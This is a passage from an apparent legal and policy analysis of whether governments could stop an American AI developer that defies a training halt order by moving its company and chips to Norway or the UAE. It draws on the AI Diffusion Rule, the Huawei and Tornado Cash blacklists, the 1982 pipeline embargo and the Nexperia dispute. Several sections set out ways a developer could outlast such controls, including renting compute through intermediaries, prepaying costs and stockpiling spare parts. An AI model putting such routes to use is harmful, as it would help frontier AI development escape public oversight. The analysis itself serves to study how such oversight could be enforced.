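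The rule would have done little to keep an American developer at home, because Norway was one of the eighteen allies. An American company with a secure data centre there could have stored its model weights in it. Officials wrote the rule out of concern about China and dependence on the Gulf states, and they did not plan for an American company trying to escape its own government.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that the limits would push other countries towards cheap Chinese technology. Supporters of the rule thought that the United States was giving up its best chance to decide where AI development took place. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the rule on Chinese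 developers renting American chips removed it. In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the old one had "never been enforced".

The withdrawal removed the control on weights along with the caps. An American company on the July list can now place as much of its computing power in the UAE as it likes without a chip licence. If the US government wanted to keep a company's weights in the country, it would have to send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the letter would have to arrive before the weights were copied abroad.

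### Custody, power and staff

The host state can take physical control of a data centre on its territory. If Washington ordered an American operator in Abu Dhabi to shut down a run that the UAE wanted to continue, Emirati police could enter the site and keep the operator's managers out. Russia did something similar in 2022, when sanctions obliged foreign leasing companies to take back their planes. It let its airlines re-register hundreds of them and keep flying them, although the owners had valid contracts.

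Chips are harder to take over than planes, because an operator can lock out users and cancel software access from another continent. The host's engineers could eventually reinstall the software, but they might not be able to resume the same run. If the operator kept the encryption keys in the United States, the stored weights would be unreadable. A model in use is harder to protect, because its weights must be in the chips' memory in usable form. In 2024 Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" for the UAE, a sealed area inside the data centre for the chips and weights, with its own entry restrictions.

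The host also supplies the electricity. At full capacity the campus could need as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The state runs the grid and can cut off that supply without Washington's consent, so American developers who move their training there also give the UAE the power to halt their projects. The war has shown another risk of depending on one site. Drones struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there.

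Local employees are the easiest people for a host government to threaten. The Washington Post later reported that in September 2021 Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to remove an opposition voting app or face prison. Google removed the app. If an Emirati engineer had an American order to shut down the machines and an Emirati order to keep them running, he would probably obey the Emirati order, because the Emirati government could arrest him.

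Host courts can help customers too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not joined the sanctions, and Microsoft had a large business there to protect.

The UAE also has money to bargain with. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its AI fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democrats call that a serious conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

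The UAE would take a large risk by defying an American order, since nearly all its advanced chips come from Nvidia and the United States could stop deliveries at once. It would be most tempted to defy the order if the run was G42's own, or if the order seemed likely to last for years. To continue an American company's run, the UAE would also need that company's engineers to cooperate, and most would presumably want to go home.

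## Huawei and Tornado Cash: blacklisting a developer outside the country

A government can still order other people to stop dealing with a developer that has moved its company, directors and money out of the country. The United States has two blacklists for this. The Commerce Department's Entity List cuts off a foreign party's supplies, and a Treasury sanctions designation cuts off its money, customers and service providers. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei went on the Entity List in 2019, and Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, came under sanctions in 2022.

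### Who has to obey each list

BIS can list a foreign company if it has specific facts suggesting that the company acts against American security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote, and no judge has to approve. After that, nobody, including foreign dealers reselling American chips, may send the company an item subject to the EAR without a licence. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) explains that foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR if they contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content. For most destinations the threshold is 25% of the goods' value. Listing does not freeze a company's money, and Americans may still buy its products.

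The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and block any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this power by adding names to its sanctions list. American banks must freeze whatever they hold for a listed party, and Americans may not trade with it, work for it or provide it services without a license from OFAC.

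American sanctions apply to American citizens and permanent residents, everyone inside the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They mostly do not apply to separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, except under a few programmes such as those on Iran and Cuba. A foreign company can still break American law by causing an American to break it, for example by sending a listed party's dollar payment through a New York bank.

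Under secondary sanctions, the United States penalises foreigners for dealing with a listed party even when no American takes part. A foreign bank might lose its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it moves dollars. OFAC can also list the foreign firm itself. Not every sanctions programme includes these penalties, but firms often avoid listed parties anyway. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He later told Le Monde that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that some European banks had also turned away people like him.

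A developer that moves abroad makes itself easier to sanction. If it reincorporates in Norway, it becomes a foreign national, and its property falls within IEEPA. The president would still have to call it an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the justices are willing to read the act narrowly. But the act expressly allows the president to block foreign property, which makes a designation much safer legally than a tariff.

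### Huawei's sixteen months

BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates on 16 May 2019 and added 46 more that August. Huawei quickly lost Google's apps on its new phones. It kept the open-source version of the Android operating system, because published code is not subject to the EAR.

Chips took much longer to cut off. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed them and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them in Taiwan. TSMC concluded that the chips contained too little American content to need a licence, and kept delivering them. Officials and journalists called this a loophole, but according to Skadden's *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020), companies were applying the rules correctly.

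Huawei also stockpiled supplies. Nikkei reported that it spent 167.4 billion yuan on chips, components and materials in 2019, 73% more than in 2018. BIS eased the transition with a temporary licence for certain dealings, which it kept extending until August 2020.

A year after the listing, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei had "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the restrictions, according to South China Morning Post's *US plans to further restrict Huawei's development of semiconductors using American technology*. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which controls some goods made abroad with American technology. According to Orrick's *International Trade & Compliance Alert* (2020), the rule now also covered items, including chip designs, that Huawei developed or produced using certain American technology or software, and items made to Huawei's designs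 in a foreign plant whose main equipment was made using such technology.

The second category applied to TSMC, which depended on American machines. A chip could now need an American licence even if it contained no American parts and went straight from Taiwan to China. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020), BIS exempted chips already in production on 15 May if they shipped within 120 days. TSMC used the time to fill existing orders. It delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million advanced chips Huawei had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies until BIS extended the rule to those on 17 August.

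TSMC's deliveries ended on 14 September 2020, 487 days after the listing. Huawei's revenue did not fall until the last quarter of that year, and the full effect appeared in 2021.

| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Main event |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | | |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | Entity List, May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | TSMC stops deliveries, September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | First full year without TSMC |
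| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | Phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, August |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | |

Huawei's phone shipments dropped from 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021, on analysts' estimates. Part of the fall in 2021 came from the sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, but Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough chips.

Huawei recovered with help from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC made using technology about one generation behind what TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. SMIC progressed slowly partly because allied governments had restricted sales of the best chip-making machines. Huawei also seems to have obtained TSMC chips through another TSMC customer. In 2024 TSMC cut off the Chinese company Sophgo after a chip matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei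 AI processor. Analysts have estimated that more than two million such chips reached Huawei.

The listing still holds Huawei back in AI. In June 2025 Kessler, the BIS head, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That was far below Nvidia's output but nearly a hundred times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, although Huawei's chips are weaker.

Huawei could wait out the cut-off because it had enormous reserves, a large home market and government support. A developer that had recently moved to Norway would have none of these. But Huawei needed millions of new chips every month for its phones, whereas a developer that already owns a working cluster may need almost none to finish a training run.

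### Sanctions on software that nobody controlled

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a ledger of cryptocurrency payments that anyone can read. A user deposits a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address, so an observer cannot tell which deposit the withdrawal came from. This works better when the pool has more users.

The pools run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. In 2020 the developers and more than 1,100 volunteers held an online ceremony that made it permanently impossible for anyone to change or delete the main contracts. On 8 August 2022 OFAC added the website, 37 of these contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used the service to launder stolen money. It replaced the listing with a broader one that November.

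The pools kept running but were used much less. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions linked to the pools. Relayers, who charge a fee to send users' withdrawals, left too. According to Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, three of the largest processed their last transaction within days, and seven of the ten largest never returned. Cryptocurrency prices had already slumped by August 2022, but that is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

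Even the ledger depended on relatively few people. In the New York Fed study, twelve "builders", who assemble transactions into blocks, produced 79% of the blocks. After a lower court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders produced more than half of the blocks that still included them.

The sanctions had much less effect on criminals than on other users. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) found that the share of depositors whose money came from centralised exchanges, which check their customers, fell from about 14% to under 3%. It also cites a study finding that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025.

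### *Van Loon* and the delisting

Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). IEEPA lets the president block "property", which Judge Don Willett's opinion took to mean something that can be owned. Owners can normally exclude others from what they own, but nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools. North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

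The Treasury argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which its own definition of property includes. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that the pools were tools for providing a service rather than the service itself. He left open whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organisation, and suggested that Congress might want to update the 1977 act.

The sanctions stayed in force after the ruling. According to the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, the Treasury tried to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts. It then removed the whole listing on 21 March 2025. By that time OFAC had kept most lawful users away for more than two and a half years, although the court found that it had no power to list at least the main pools. A developer under sanctions might likewise win in court long after its customers had left.

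Use of Tornado Cash recovered quickly once the listing ended. Bitquery counted 69% more deposits in April 2025 than in March, and 134% more depositing wallets. An earlier study of three blockchains, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), found only a limited rebound, but Bitquery's data through August 2026 show deposits slightly above their old peak. However, about a third fewer people use the service, and many of the new deposits are tiny.

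The court's ruling did not protect the developers. Unlock Blockchain reports that a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 an American jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering charge.

### Weights that are already public

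Published model weights resemble the unchangeable pools in that the developer cannot recall the copies. On Willett's reasoning, OFAC would have trouble treating a stranger's copy as the developer's property. The Treasury could reply that the developer still owns the copyright or can enforce its licence terms. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the ruling may not apply to software that someone still controls. That would include a model the developer offers only from its own servers.

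A private copy in a Norwegian data centre is easier to classify as property, because the developer owns it and can keep others out. OFAC could block it, but a listing would not delete the file or stop anyone in Norway from running it.

Sanctions would probably reduce the use of a published model less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash. The mixer gave its remaining users less privacy as others left, whereas a model works equally well however many people use it. American hosting sites would probably remove the weights, and careful businesses would switch to another model. The effect would be greatest for the largest models, which few people can run without renting powerful servers. But a foreign laboratory that had already downloaded the weights and owned enough chips could keep running the model as before.

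Washington discussed controls on downloadable Chinese models in the summer of 2026. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter on 24 July supporting continued access to them. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban but supported controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it.

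### Are model weights "informational materials"?

IEEPA also contains an exemption that could protect weights. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress broadened in 1994, the president may not use the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies regardless of format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and artworks. It does not cover exports that the government already controls on certain security grounds.

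Courts applied the exemption to software in 2020, after President Trump used IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the ban before it took full effect. They found that it would at least indirectly restrict the videos and messages users exchanged, even though the order targeted business transactions with TikTok. The rulings were preliminary, and the government later dropped its appeals. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok.

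A developer could make a similar argument about its model. Downloaded weights are information in a digital format, much like a film on a disk. Even if the file falls outside the exemption, the model's answers are text, as in a book or a letter. Legion LegalTech raised this point in its lawsuit over the June 2026 order, according to Harvard Law Review, but the case ended before a judge considered it.

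The government could reply that people mostly use weights to run a machine and cannot read them for ideas. OFAC's regulations also exclude material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a model generates its answers only after a customer asks. This second objection is strong against paid access to a model, because the customer is buying a service as well as text, but it does not apply to finished weights that the developer has published.

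IEEPA's exemption does not limit the Entity List, where the EAR's exception for published software applies instead. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule also left out models with public weights, as Jenner & Block notes. A developer that had published its model would therefore have a good argument under either system that Americans may keep downloading it. But neither exception would unfreeze the developer's bank account or let it buy chips.

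### If both lists named a relocated AI developer

BIS added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu kept releasing models and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later. Some members of Congress want to use both lists against Chinese AI companies. Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to AllMind, a financial news aggregator, the bill would have officials identify foreign firms that copy American models through mass queries and consider them for both lists.

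Suppose an American developer defies a halt order, reincorporates in Norway and runs its own chips there. The table shows what it would lose under each list if Norway did nothing.

| What the developer needs | Entity List | Sanctions designation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already installed | Keeps them, but loses licensed parts and updates | Keeps them, but loses American support |
| New chips | Supplier needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse | American suppliers must stop |
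| Rented computing | No general ban | American cloud companies must stop; others may leave |
| Bank accounts | Not affected | Frozen in the United States; dollar payments blocked; foreign banks may leave |
| American customers | May keep buying | Must stop, unless the informational materials exemption applies |
| American staff | May stay, but may not bring controlled technology | Must stop work unless OFAC licenses them |
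| Weights already in Norway | Keeps them | Keeps them |

The rule on staff would hurt a formerly American developer far more than Huawei. Most of the developer's engineers might be American citizens, who would risk up to 20 years in prison if they knowingly kept working for it. Some could give up their citizenship, but that takes time. The developer could keep its Norwegian and other foreign employees, but they would have to decide whether to stay at a company that most banks avoided.

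If the developer rented its chips from Microsoft or Amazon, a designation could stop its training within hours. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies already measure each customer's use and could, in principle, withdraw access in real time. But the developer could rent through intermediaries under other names, as Chinese firms reportedly have, or split its work between smaller clusters. An Entity List designation alone would do little, because the November 2026 rule on renting would not cover a Norwegian company.

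If the developer owned its chips, it could probably finish a run already under way. Hardware failures would be a growing problem because it could not easily replace broken parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. Engineers can restart after many of these failures, and a developer that expected a listing would bring spares. For its next cluster, it might turn to Huawei, which has little reason to follow an American blacklist but also has few AI chips to spare.

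The developer would also have to pay for electricity and salaries without dollars. A Norwegian bank could lawfully keep the developer's account open in kroner unless Norway adopted the sanctions, but it would risk its own access to American banks for a single customer. A rich backer could remove much of that pressure by paying a year's bills before the listing, since a large training run takes only a few months.

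## Contradictory orders: the 1982 gas pipeline embargo and Nexperia

A blacklist hurts a relocated developer most when the host state lets its banks and suppliers comply with it. If the host wants the project, it can order them to ignore the blacklist, or order the developer to keep working. A company with staff and machines in both countries is then subject to conflicting orders from the two governments.

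A developer can often obey both governments. If the United States orders it to stop and Britain gives no order, the developer can stop without breaking British law, much as Manus could obey Beijing because Singapore did not object. The orders conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other, for example when one government orders the developer to stop and the other orders it to keep operating or hand over the model.

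### The compressors at Le Havre

In 1981 Western European manufacturers were preparing to equip a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. That December Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European factories could still supply most of what the pipeline needed, so on 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made equipment under American licences. The extension applied even to contracts they had already signed.

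The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to deliver. Britain already had a law it could use, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed mainly out of anger at American antitrust cases. In August the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used it to forbid four companies from complying with the embargo. One was John Brown Engineering, which built turbines in Scotland around parts from the American company General Electric.

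France went further and requisitioned the goods. Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Dallas company Dresser Industries, had built compressors for the pipeline, and on 23 August the French government ordered it to deliver them. Its parent asked a federal judge in Washington to stop the Commerce Department from punishing the company, but the judge refused. Three compressors left Le Havre on a Soviet freighter on 26 August. Commerce immediately barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and the parent company cut off its French engineers' access to the Pittsburgh computer that held their technical data.

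This was a true conflict, since Paris required the delivery that Washington prohibited. The managers in France obeyed the French government, which could arrest them. Washington could punish the subsidiary only by cutting off its future supplies and its data connection, and by the time it did so the compressors were at sea.

### Sensor

A Dutch court decided a similar case within weeks. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors used to look for oil and gas, from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Sensor replied that it had to respect the embargo as a subsidiary of an American corporation. The buyer sued, and in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* the district court at The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver on 17 September 1982.

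The judge rejected three possible grounds of jurisdiction for the American order. Nationality did not support it, because Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries recognised companies by their place of incorporation. The protective principle did not apply because it covers threats to a state's security or credit, not setbacks to its foreign policy. The effects principle failed because selling Dutch geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct effect inside the United States.

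The judge thought the answer might be different for a rule aimed at Americans who set up a foreign company to evade the embargo. Sensor had not been set up for that purpose. An AI company that American founders incorporated in the Netherlands the week after a halt order would have a harder time escaping the order.

### Why the embargo failed

Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November 1982, 148 days after he extended them. He announced at the same time that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but the French government promptly denied being part of any such agreement.

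The allies' determination probably did more to defeat the embargo than the weakness of its legal case. Europe was in recession and the contracts meant jobs. Many of the goods were nearly finished. European governments also resented being asked to give up this trade while American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Washington could have kept punishing European companies, but it needed their governments' support in the Cold War, and every penalty gave foreign buyers reason to fear that an American supplier might abandon them.

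The 2020 order that stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei was legally similar, since it also applied to foreign factories using American technology. But Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to keep delivering. American claims of authority over foreign companies can work well for years in countries whose governments tolerate them, but can fail within a few months in a country whose government does not.

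### Nexperia's two halves

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe and has most of them cut up and packaged in Dongguan, in southern China. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia as chief executive.

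Wingtech had been on the American Entity List since December 2024. At the end of September 2025, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). The rule covered Nexperia. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption.

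On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business. It did not stop production. Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. The minister accused Zhang of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

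Nexperia's European managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. On 7 October it suspended Zhang and handed control of all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in the decision. Wingtech still owns the shares but cannot vote them.

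China's commerce ministry had banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October, so the Dutch headquarters could not get its finished chips. The management in Dongguan told employees to take instructions from it and not from Nijmegen. By the end of the month the Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers searched for substitute chips.

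The governments backed down before the company had recovered. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China began to allow chip exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, calling this "a constructive step" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). But the court's measures stayed in force. By February 2026 the Chinese arm was reportedly looking for its own wafer suppliers, while the European arm wanted to expand its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to EW Magazine's *Rechter wil onderzoek naar Nexperia, oplossing conflict ver weg* (2026).

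### The position in November 2026

The two halves now operate separately. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said on 10 November that they might still reunite and that Wingtech should receive compensation if they did not. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier.

The dispute has moved into the courts of both countries. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of the company. The court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliated equipment maker. Nexperia then sued Wingtech in Amsterdam for about $2 billion. It also won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

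At the start of November the Dongguan court barred six respondents from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw its claims in China and not to enforce the Dongguan ruling, or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal. It argues that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China, and that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's measures may face liability there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

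Wingtech could probably obey both rulings. Chinese law does not require it to sue, so it could drop its claims and not use the Dongguan ruling. In October 2025, when the Dutch minister forbade changes to the company and Beijing forbade exports, Nexperia could likewise comply with both orders, though it would lose much of its business. The two courts' orders would truly conflict if the Dutch court told its administrator to sell shares that the Dongguan court has frozen. That could happen, since the court-appointed managers have proposed a restructuring that would leave Wingtech with only a minority stake outside China. BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule expires on 10 January 2027, which gives the managers another reason to get Wingtech's stake below 50%.

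### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking statute is meant to help a company under contradictory orders by giving it a legal reason to refuse the foreign one. It can also make things worse, because the company may then face a penalty whichever order it obeys.

The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted non-American companies, according to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, a note on the leading case. Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex unless the European Commission permits it, and Article 6 lets companies recover losses caused by those laws. Under Article 4, EU authorities do not recognise foreign judgments that enforce them (Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022)).

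The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 5 in December 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran in November 2018, days after the United States put the bank back under sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued in Hamburg, arguing that Telekom was illegally obeying American law.

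The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5 applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a national court may cancel the termination, unless that would expose the company to disproportionate losses. The court also considered it relevant that Telekom had not asked the Commission for permission to comply. The Hamburg court had doubted that asking would help much, because the Commission granted permission sparingly and the risk of losing money was not enough on its own (Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20*).

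Most large European companies left Iran anyway after 2018, fearing American secondary sanctions. The statute would currently protect an AI developer even less, because its annex does not list American export controls or a halt order. The Commission can add a law to the annex, but doing so took about two months in 2018.

China has built a wider set of rules. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* says the commerce ministry's rules of January 2021 cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese parties from doing business with third countries. Later that year, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbade anyone to carry out or assist "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies and let the victims sue. The State Council added rules on enforcing the law in March 2025. Zhang Jie's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from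 Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech's lawsuit in Dongguan also uses the phrase "discriminatory restrictive measures". Nexperia's Dutch managers may therefore owe damages in China for doing what a Dutch court appointed them to do.

In April 2026 the State Council went further with Decree 835, on "improper" foreign jurisdiction. The decree provides for a "malicious entity list", a right to sue for damages, and orders forbidding companies to carry out a foreign measure (China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes it mainly as a stronger and more orderly version of existing tools. The commerce ministry soon issued its first blocking order against American sanctions, according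 to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. If Beijing issued a blocking order against the Dutch court's ruling, Wingtech could no longer obey both.

### Foreign compulsion in American courts

If another government forces a company to disobey an American order, the company can ask an American court to excuse it. Judges consider both fairness and comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws.

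In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company was suing to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War. The trial judge ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities forbade this under their secrecy laws. The company handed over more than 190,000 documents but withheld others, and the judge dismissed its claim. The Supreme Court reinstated the case because the company had tried in good faith to comply and could not do so fully without risking prosecution. The trial judge could still draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records. The justices left open whether the company had "deliberately courted legal impediments", as the government had suggested.

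*Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) is much less generous. American states accused London reinsurers of conspiring to limit the insurance available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The justices found, five to four, that there was no true conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would also have weighed each country's connection to the conduct and its interest in regulating it.

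Courts also have to decide whether a foreign government compelled the company to act. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), American buyers of vitamin C had won about $147 million from Chinese exporters for fixing prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the exporters to coordinate. An appeals court ruled for the exporters because it thought it had to accept that statement, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Judges must give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law, but they may also look at the statute, the context and the government's earlier statements. The appeals court reconsidered the case on that basis in 2021 and again sided with the exporters.

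None of these cases involved a government enforcing an urgent security order. The Dresser case comes closest, and the judge did not help the company.

### Laboratories in two countries, machines in a third

Suppose an American developer has laboratories in San Francisco and London, and trains its models in a data centre that its Norwegian subsidiary owns. The table shows what the developer's legal position would be under different combinations of orders.

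| Order to stop | What the other governments do | Can the developer obey everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | Yes, by stopping everywhere |
| Britain | Nothing | Yes; London must stop, but San Francisco may be able to continue |
| United States | Britain forbids the London company to comply | Only if it has its own reason to stop |
| United States | Norway says training is lawful | Yes, by stopping everywhere |
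| United States | Norway orders the machines to keep running | No |
| United States, which also bans transfer of the weights | Norway orders the developer to hand them over | No |

If Norway merely permits the training, the developer has no excuse in an American court under *Hartford Fire*, and its directors in San Francisco would have to stop the run.

A British direction under the 1980 Act could address only foreign measures that regulate international trade, and only their effect outside the foreign state's territory. An American ban on sending weights to London would easily qualify. A ban on training would be harder to bring under the Act, since Washington would call it a safety rule. Even if the minister used the Act, he could not force the parent to keep paying for the London laboratory or to let its staff log in. In 1982 Dresser cut off its French subsidiary's access to a computer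 in Pittsburgh, and the parent could do the same to its London researchers from California in a few minutes.

A Norwegian order to keep operating would put the developer in the position of Dresser France. The Norwegian managers could go to prison for stopping and the American directors for continuing. Under *Rogers*, the directors' best defence would be to show that they had tried everything they could to comply, such as asking Oslo for an exemption, revoking passwords and withdrawing American staff. A letter from the Norwegian government would help to show that its order was binding, though under *Animal Science* the judge could check whether it was. If the directors had lobbied for the order, or moved the machines to Norway because they expected one, they would have sought the conflict themselves and could expect little sympathy from the court.

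The split at Nexperia hurt both halves because each needed what the other made. A Norwegian data centre that already held the weights, the training code and enough engineers would need much less from San Francisco, so it could finish the run even if the American half of the company stopped completely. It would also have time. Karremans suspended his order after 50 days and Reagan lifted his after 148, while DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 57 days.

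## Asking allies to enforce: Spycatcher, Meng Wanzhou and chip-making tools

The pipeline and Nexperia disputes became complicated because each government acted without the other's agreement. A home state can instead ask the host state for help. Suppose an American developer under a halt order moved its training to Norway. Even if the Norwegian government did not want to protect the developer, a Norwegian court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the American order. Norwegian police could help with a criminal case, but usually only if the conduct was also a crime under Norwegian law, and the help would seldom come quickly.

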